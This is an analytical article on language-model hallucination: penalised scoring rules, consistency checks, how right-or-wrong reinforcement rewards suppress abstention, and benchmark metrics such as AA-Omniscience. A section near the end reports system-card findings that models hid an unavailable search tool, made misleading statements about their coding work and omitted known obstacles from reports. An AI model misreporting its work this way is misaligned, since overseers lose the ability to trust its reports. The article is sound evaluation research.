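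In the check, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise the reply is "I don't know".

Some evidence suggests this could work. Wei and colleagues had several models answer each question 100 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. But comparing answers can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

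The models first answered under a closed rubric, with no mention of scoring, and then answered again under an open rubric that stated the credit for abstaining. Each cell below gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
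| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The L = 0 columns show plain accuracy. With a closed rubric, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. At L = 1, the same replies scored higher with the check than without it.

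The two closed columns score the same replies, so subtracting one from the other gives the error share. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced the error share from about 28% to 9% and lowered accuracy by 10 points. For Grok 4, it reduced the error share from about 47% to 15% and lowered accuracy by 13 points. In both cases, the check prevented roughly two errors for each correct answer lost.

With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0. At L = 0, however, the check was a different procedure. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so when its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining. The gain at L = 0 therefore doesn't show that a model can abstain on inconsistent answers without lowering its score. Kalai and colleagues can switch procedures because an open rubric specifies the penalty for errors.

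Stating the rule helped even without the check. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, though Gemini 3 Pro gained only 0.03. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the rule helped about as much as running the check with a closed rubric.

When the question stated the higher stakes of L = 3 or L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Under the rule for L = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, but fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

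The check improved the scores at these penalties too, but the closed-rubric figures suggest that it is not enough by itself. At L = 3, the same error shares imply that, with the check, Gemini 3 Pro would score about 0.34, GPT-5 about zero, and the other two still below zero. Kalai and colleagues chose this check because it is simple, and they mention that more effective methods exist. They ran the models at default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table is a poor guide to which of the four is best.

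### Objections to penalising errors

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that some models come close to 100% accuracy on tests like SimpleQA, which leaves almost no room for hallucination there. Better models will still need penalties for wrong answers, because accuracy scoring favours a guess even when a model can't find the answer, either because the information is unavailable or the question is ambiguous.

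A more practical problem is that users rarely say how serious a wrong answer would be for them. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use here, and that with suitable scoring these rubrics could also test whether a model recognises when an error would be serious. A company that builds a product on a model could state the threshold for its users, since it knows whether they are looking up acronyms or weight limits.

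That would help only if models followed the threshold, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises several experiments with stated scoring rules. In one, models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. In another, the reward for abstaining had far more influence than the penalty for errors, although the two should be interchangeable. In a third, instructing a model to abstain changed its behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. The *Nature* experiment is more encouraging, since abstention usually rose with the threshold. Its main results come from prompts that offered credit for abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues report similar performance in a small test with penalties.

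People may also dislike an assistant that often says "I don't know". GPT-5-mini did so on 63% of questions in the rerun, which would be intolerable in everyday use, though SimpleQA's questions were selected for difficulty. Someone who would rather have a doubtful answer than none can set L to one third, which lowers the threshold to 25%. A high penalty makes sense only where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

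Designers of a scoring rule also have to decide which abstentions deserve credit, as well as how much. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back from actions they should not take. In 17.8% of the runs where abstaining was correct, the agent took no critical action but did not tell the user why. The benchmark counts this as a failure because "a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on". Giving these runs full credit would raise the main score of one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24 points and noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models.

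The method in the *Nature* experiment takes more computation than an ordinary chatbot because it generates two answers and compares them, rather than generating one. The experiment cost $2,778.56, including grading. Spread over the 4,326 questions and five versions of the prompt, this comes to between one and four cents per question for each model's two answers and check. That is trivial for a legal or medical question but not for a free service with millions of users. A fairer test would give the unchecked model the same budget, perhaps by letting it reason for longer. Stating the rule in the prompt adds almost nothing to the cost, and it accounted for a good part of the improvement in some models.

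Finally, SimpleQA's three grades, right, wrong and abstained, don't include one for hedged answers. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect, even if it admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are crude and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

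The hedges that models add unprompted are not very informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedges carry some information, but hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did no better on ambiguous questions, mentioning the missing context or the meaning they had assumed in only 5.7% of answers. Giving credit for hedges would therefore do little to separate these models today, though it might give developers a reason to make hedges more reliable.

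### Adoption by late 2026

Anthropic penalizes wrong answers in some of its own tests. Its "net score" is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the L = 1 rule. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, this is the key measure in the company's tests of factual hallucination. On a set of difficult questions that Anthropic wrote, the model was right on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9% and wrong on the remaining 27%, for a net score of about 33.

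Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when answering factual questions without outside sources. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Its accuracy was higher, but its net score was slightly lower, a difference within the margin of error. The card covers factual hallucinations in its alignment chapter, separately from the capability tests, whereas Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalize wrong answers.

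The public leaderboard *AA-Omniscience* (2025) deducts points for wrong answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, has moved toward encouraging guesses. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, it runs a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA that Google revised. Google scores this version with an F-score, but Epoch AI reports plain accuracy. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has also told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and asked them for a single best guess.

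Epoch AI had found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made accuracy a poor comparison of what the models knew. With the new instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction is in effect an open rubric with L = 0, and it removes the kind of advantage that o4-mini had over GPT-5-mini. But Epoch AI also retired the earlier scores, and the new ones don't measure how often a model will guess without being asked to.

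## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, found them more capable than other public models. But in OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, the reasoning model it replaced.

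OpenAI (2025) published the figures in the two models' system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The test, PersonQA, consists of questions on publicly available facts about people. The card also gives results for SimpleQA. The card doesn't define "hallucination rate" precisely, but accuracy and hallucination rate never add up to more than 100%, so the rate is probably the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. The remainder would then be questions it declined to answer.

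| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3, PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini, PersonQA | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| o1, SimpleQA | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3, SimpleQA | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less world knowledge. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

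The table fits this explanation. Per hundred PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, o3 leads by 12 points, but o1 leads if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The result is also hard to use as evidence about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI trained o1 that way too. The comparison shows that a better reasoner can hallucinate more, but not which part of the training was responsible.

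### How a right-or-wrong reward trains abstention away

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually starts with problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model attempts each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

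Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question it can barely answer. It replies "I don't know" twice and guesses eight times, three of them correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.3. Training makes the three correct guesses more likely and the other seven attempts less likely, treating the two abstentions the same as the five wrong answers. Because the guesses earned 0.375 on average and the abstentions earned nothing, the model will guess more often next time, and the same pressure continues until it hardly abstains at all.

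If every guess is wrong, all ten attempts get zero reward, so training on that question neither encourages nor discourages guessing. But a model doesn't learn a separate habit for each question, so a willingness to guess that was rewarded on other questions can carry over to this one.

An accuracy leaderboard creates the same incentive, but it affects the model only through developers' choices, while a training reward changes the model directly, thousands of times. The usual training problems also all have answers, so training never includes a case in which refusing to answer would have been right.

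### Evidence from unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by comparing the same models before and after training. They took four open models with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained them by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They gave the models questions that have no answer. Some were factual, such as where all aliens are located. Others were competition problems that they used OpenAI's o3-mini to make unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition.

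In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1", so it no longer has a single answer. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and presented 37 as the only answer. That answer fits if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but 7 still fits too.

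Shi and colleagues call the loss of refusals a "hallucination tax". Training reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. After training, none of the four models refused more than 2% of the 246 spoiled problems that people had checked, even though every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets that include false premises, missing details, outdated information and questions nobody can answer. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Not all of this evidence concerns rewards, because the reasoning models included a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written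 reasoning. Imitation can pass on a habit of always answering without any reward for guessing.

The evidence from images is weaker. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) blame reinforcement learning for making models fabricate details to please the user. They note that Qwen3-VL-8B reasons better than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B but hallucinates more overall on their 2,170 questions (32.7% against 29.8%). But released models differ in their data and design as well as in their use of reinforcement learning. The newer Qwen model also hallucinated much less in the references category (19.5% against 38.5%). Zhou and colleagues concede that some of the apparent excess of hallucinations in Google's Gemini models comes from their longer answers, because the excess mostly disappears when each claim is checked separately.

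The controlled experiment is therefore the best evidence that a right-or-wrong reward causes the damage, but it tested only small models, on questions that had something wrong with them. PersonQA questions do have answers, so for them the argument rests more on the arithmetic of the reward.

### A default refusal and what switches it off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) suggests what training might be changing inside a model. It traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question, using "features", which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks a question, features for "can't answer" are active by default. If the question names someone familiar, features for known entities become active and suppress the refusal.

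The model recognised Michael Jordan's name and answered basketball when asked which sport he plays. It declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the signal for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. The model recognised Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and this suppressed its refusal to answer. When asked to name one of his papers, it gave a famous paper that he did not write.

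The experiment with Batkin is unusually strong evidence because the researchers changed the signal and the answer changed. But they studied only one model, could follow only part of its calculations, and didn't compare the signal before and after reinforcement learning. A reward for guessing might weaken the default refusal or make the familiarity signal easier to trigger. Either would explain the results of Shi and colleagues, but nobody has shown that either happens.

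A signal of this kind should fail most often on invented names that sound ordinary. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) found that pattern in computer code, though they did not look inside the models. They gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, which either posed a mathematically impossible task or required a software package that doesn't exist. The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Two thirds of the hallucinations had no caveat.

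The models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but when a fictional package had a correctly spelled, plausible name, they invented code for it 94% of the time. When asked about dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, supplied an installation command, several options and a security tip. In all, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such errors are a security risk as well as a source of broken programs, because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install the package.

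Larger model size helped much more with theoretically impossible tasks than with nonexistent packages and features. On the impossible tasks, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of at least 80 billion. On nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This difference would make sense if a model can work out that a task is contradictory but has to remember whether a package exists.

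Longer reasoning also left some prompts unanswered. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, but on 28 of 361 prompts it reached its token limit while reasoning and never replied. Five of those prompts still had no answer after Dasu and colleagues raised the limit to 131,072 tokens.

### Paying for refusals, and for honest confidence

Developers can keep reinforcement learning and change what it rewards. If a model is 30% sure of its best answer, a guess scores 0.3 on average under the usual reward and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model guesses.

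Shi and colleagues kept the 1-or-0 reward but replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earns 1. Suppose a model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and a 30% chance to its answer being right if the problem is answerable. Guessing then earns 0.3 × (1 − u) on average, and refusing earns u, so refusing is better when u is above about 23%. When u is zero, the model should still guess, however unlikely its answer is to be right. The method therefore teaches a model to detect unanswerable problems more than to admit when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one.

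It worked well on three of the four models. In each cell below, the first figure shows the result after ordinary training and the second shows the result after training with the unanswerable problems. SelfAware contains the unanswerable factual questions, GSM8K is school mathematics, and AMC23 is a 2023 mathematics competition.

| | Refusals, spoiled problems | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC23 |
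|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for most of their tests, including MATH-500, where three of the four models lost no accuracy. The description seems generous for AMC23, where all four models got worse and three lost between 7 and 10 points. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain even though each figure averages eight runs.

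The effect on answerable factual questions is unknown, because all five tests of answerable questions are mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to that score. The training data may also have encouraged some overcaution. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's altered problems and judged about 13% of the alterations unsuccessful. If an altered problem was still solvable, training rewarded the model for refusing to solve it.

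A second approach penalizes wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the L = 1 rule from benchmark scoring. At 30% confidence, a guess has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better to abstain.

On a hundred such questions, the model avoids 70 wrong answers but unavoidably gives up 30 right ones. Across four tests of factual knowledge, *TruthRL* reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning and a 21.1% higher truthfulness score. These results come mainly from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The truthfulness score is right answers minus wrong ones, so if both figures are percentage points, accuracy must have fallen by about 8 points.

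The penalty also fixes one threshold during training, in this case 50%, for every later use of the model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid choosing a threshold. Their model gives an answer and also states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. When the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out at

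p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears only if q equals p, so the model gets the highest reward by stating its real confidence. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The first term rises with p, so the reward still favors the answer most likely to be right.

The model that is 30% sure receives an average reward of 0.09 if it reports 30% confidence. If it reports 90%, the average is 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. Under the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.3 in both cases.

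On a 7-billion-parameter model, Damani and colleagues found that this reward greatly improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions not seen in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But the method doesn't teach the model to abstain. Even at 30% confidence, the expected reward for answering is 0.09, which is above zero, so the model keeps answering and attaches a low confidence score. Developers then have to hide the doubtful answers or persuade users to read the scores. If they hide answers, the loss of coverage depends on the confidence threshold they choose.

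All these rewards require a question with a known answer. For a biography or a report, a program can instead search for relevant documents and check the text against them. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 only if this check finds no errors in the reply. They chose this over rewarding the share of correct claims, which also improved factuality but made the replies worse in other ways.

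The method reduced hallucination in long replies by 39.3% in Qwen3 reasoning models of up to 8 billion parameters. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the models gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers, partly because they learned to answer "I don't know". They did not get worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions.

A reply that makes no claims contains no errors, so this reward alone would favour empty answers. A second term, common in reinforcement learning, counters this by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The method also depends on the search, because the model loses its reward if the retrieved documents contradict a true claim and may keep it if they don't mention a false one.

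None of these experiments used a leading commercial model, and the companies that build such models rarely disclose the rewards they train with. The experiments do show that much of the problem persists because training has neglected it. Shi and colleagues restored most refusals with a small change to the training data, which lowered accuracy by a few points. Calibration improved with no measured drawback. Abstaining still lowers accuracy on questions where a guess is often right, so a trade-off remains there.

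### OpenAI's figures after o3

OpenAI's next reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, reversed the trend. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* tested models on real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing allowed, and counted the factual claims in their replies. It covered two reasoning models, o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking, and two models that reply without long reasoning, GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main.

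| | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

These percentages imply that o3 made roughly 1.1 false claims per reply and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3. The new model therefore made about 0.8 fewer false claims per reply, but also 0.5 fewer correct ones. It also made fewer errors than gpt-5-main, so reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model hallucinate more. But the models could look things up, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would do on PersonQA from memory.

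Progress since then has been uneven. The news site Aigazine reports figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, in which 7.3% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking contained at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In the earlier test, GPT-5 Thinking made major errors in only 4.8% of replies, yet 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, compared with 1.1% in this one. The tests must differ, so these figures can't be added to the table above, and only comparisons within each test mean much.

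OpenAI has announced relative improvements for some later models. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%. These percentages don't show how many errors remain, which a hospital would also need to know when deciding whether to use the model.

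The flagged conversations have since become the main test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, they are the only test in the chapter on hallucinations. The card gives two measures: whether the model makes any factual error, and whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the first measure and significantly better on the second, especially at settings with little reasoning. Two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also list only this test under hallucinations.

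OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection can also exaggerate a new model's advantage over older ones. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, then on a test made only of questions the first model got wrong, the first will fail nearly everything and the second will fail about 10%, though they are equally accurate overall. Some of Astra's advantage could arise this way, because the conversations come from users of OpenAI's earlier models. The size of the effect depends on which models made the original errors.

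The test also doesn't separate correct answers from abstentions, so it can't show whether Astra answers more questions correctly or abstains more often. Anthropic's test of difficult factual questions counts unsure replies separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview's accuracy on that test was about 19 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's.

Other tests in the Astra card cover what a model tells users about its own work. In one, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable, then checked whether the final reply disclosed that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra did. On coding tasks selected to elicit misreporting, Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra.

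That improvement did not fully carry over to the next version. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to OpenAI's November system card (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A report with such omissions can mislead even if every statement in it is true, so counting factual errors would not detect the problem.

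## Accuracy against wrong answers on the AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* counts correct answers and abstentions separately, unlike OpenAI's test on flagged conversations. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025 and revised its questions in October 2026 for v1.1.

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then filtered and revised the questions. Artificial Analysis tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough.

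The model has to answer without documents or tools. Artificial Analysis instructs it to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know, and tells it that not knowing is better than answering wrongly. This is a vague open rubric, since it ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify a penalty for wrong answers. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible answers counts as not attempted.

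### What a 73% hallucination rate means

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, out of N questions. *AA-Omniscience* defines three measures:

accuracy = c/N

net score = 100 × (c − i)/N

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score is the L = 1 rule, multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is easier to misread, because it leaves out every question the model got right. The questions it does include make up a share of 1 − accuracy of the whole test, so

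error share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest it had measured, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32.8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly. Since Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

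Some published accounts misstate what the hallucination rate measures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Both figures can't hold under that definition, because a model that gets 54% of the questions right can get at most 46% wrong. The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so this model got about 40% of all questions wrong (88% of 46%). Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, makes the same mistake by writing that this Google model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. The true share must be lower, since the 4.2% applies only to questions that Carbon did not answer correctly.

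Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers more directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both measures, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%, which sounds high for the model with the best score.

Learning more can even raise the rate. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still gets 20 wrong, but the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

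As a result, a model can score lower on the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, after answering more questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred, where it used to abstain. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.1 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14 points. Its index score would fall slightly even though it gave no more wrong answers than before. If it had previously answered that question wrongly instead of abstaining, both parts of its score would improve.

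Including the rate in a headline ranking gives developers a reason to reduce wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. But the net score would do the same without penalizing knowledge.

### Low rates from models that hardly answer

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on v1.1, both about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. On the old version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. Small models can store few obscure facts, so they don't know the answers to most of the test, and a rate this low means that they abstain on nearly all of those questions.

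A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate when the benchmark launched, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so by the formula it got about 22% of the questions wrong. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was far more accurate, at 39%, but its rate was 81%, so it got about 49% wrong.

The net score also had a weakness at launch, because a program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models tested. *AA-Omniscience* suggests reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, so that a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of zero. The problem is less pressing now because the best models score far above zero, so a program that always abstains no longer comes near the top.

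### When the cautious model is the better choice

A buyer choosing between two models can work out which penalty makes them equally good. A model's average score per question is its accuracy minus L times its error share. Setting the two scores equal gives

L = (difference in accuracy)/(difference in error share)

Above this penalty, the model with fewer wrong answers is the better choice. The corresponding confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L), equals the share of right answers among the extra answers from the model that attempts more questions, leaving aside partially correct ones.

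Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives figures for comparing models on the old version of the test. At the end of September, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it got 7.5% of the questions wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so it got about 19% wrong. Per hundred questions, Astra gave 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones. The break-even penalty between the two is 13/11.4, or about 1.1. It is also about 1.1 between Argon and Fable 5.1.

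The table gives the scores per hundred questions at several penalties. The published figures are rounded, so the last column could be off by several points.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 43 | −4 | −147 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 44 | 6 | −107 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 42 | 28 | −18 |

The three models are practically tied at L = 1, the penalty that Artificial Analysis uses, even though one gets three times as many questions wrong as another. At L = 3, Argon is clearly the best. At L = 9, all three do worse than a program that always abstains.

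Fable 5.2 is harder to beat. On v1.1 it gets 79% right and 12% wrong, and the cautious models' break-even penalty depends on their own accuracy. The three highest net scores on v1.1 all belong to Fable 5.2, at different settings for how long it reasons, and the third is 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon and Carbon can therefore have an accuracy of at most about 66%, or they would rank higher. Three possible values give these results:

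| Accuracy of the cautious model | Share it gets wrong | Break-even penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 65% |

Argon's 50% on the old version is a reasonable guide to its result on v1.1, though v1.1 is harder for most models. If that figure holds, Argon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a right answer saves a clerk ten minutes and a wrong one takes an hour to fix, L is 6 and the clerk should use Argon. Someone collecting ideas to check later should use Fable 5.2.

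These penalties reflect how the models behaved under one set of instructions. Stating a higher penalty for wrong answers in the prompt can make a model abstain more often, as it did in the SimpleQA experiment, so a buyer may be able to make Fable 5.2 more cautious and bring it closer to Argon.

### Why Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%

Artificial Analysis changed the test between September and November and warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the change in the score of Google's model does not necessarily mean it became less prone to wrong answers. The new version, V1.1, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or contained errors.

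Its methodology doesn't explain Argon's result in particular. The grading model is unlikely to be the cause, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had already switched to GPT-5.6 Luna in August and uses the same grader for v1.1. Removing easy questions can't explain the fall in Argon's hallucination rate either. Correct answers don't count towards that rate, so deleting a question that Argon answered correctly lowers its accuracy but leaves the rate unchanged.

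The corrected questions are a more plausible cause. If the official answer to a question is wrong, or the question has two valid answers, a model can lose a point for a correct answer. Such questions matter most for a model that makes few real mistakes. Suppose Argon had lost points this way on 5% of the old questions. That would account for 10 of the 15 percentage points in its old rate, but the same number of flawed questions would make up only about a fifth of Fable 5.1's wrong answers. The new questions may also concern facts that Argon more easily recognises as unfamiliar, or Google may have updated the model, which only selected users could access in September. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

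### More right answers and fewer wrong ones

A model can become more accurate and more cautious at the same time. The next table shows the models that led on net score, with error shares calculated as accuracy minus net score.

| | Leading model | Accuracy | Net score | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, launch | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 5 | 31% |
| Later that month | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 13 | 40% |
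| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% |
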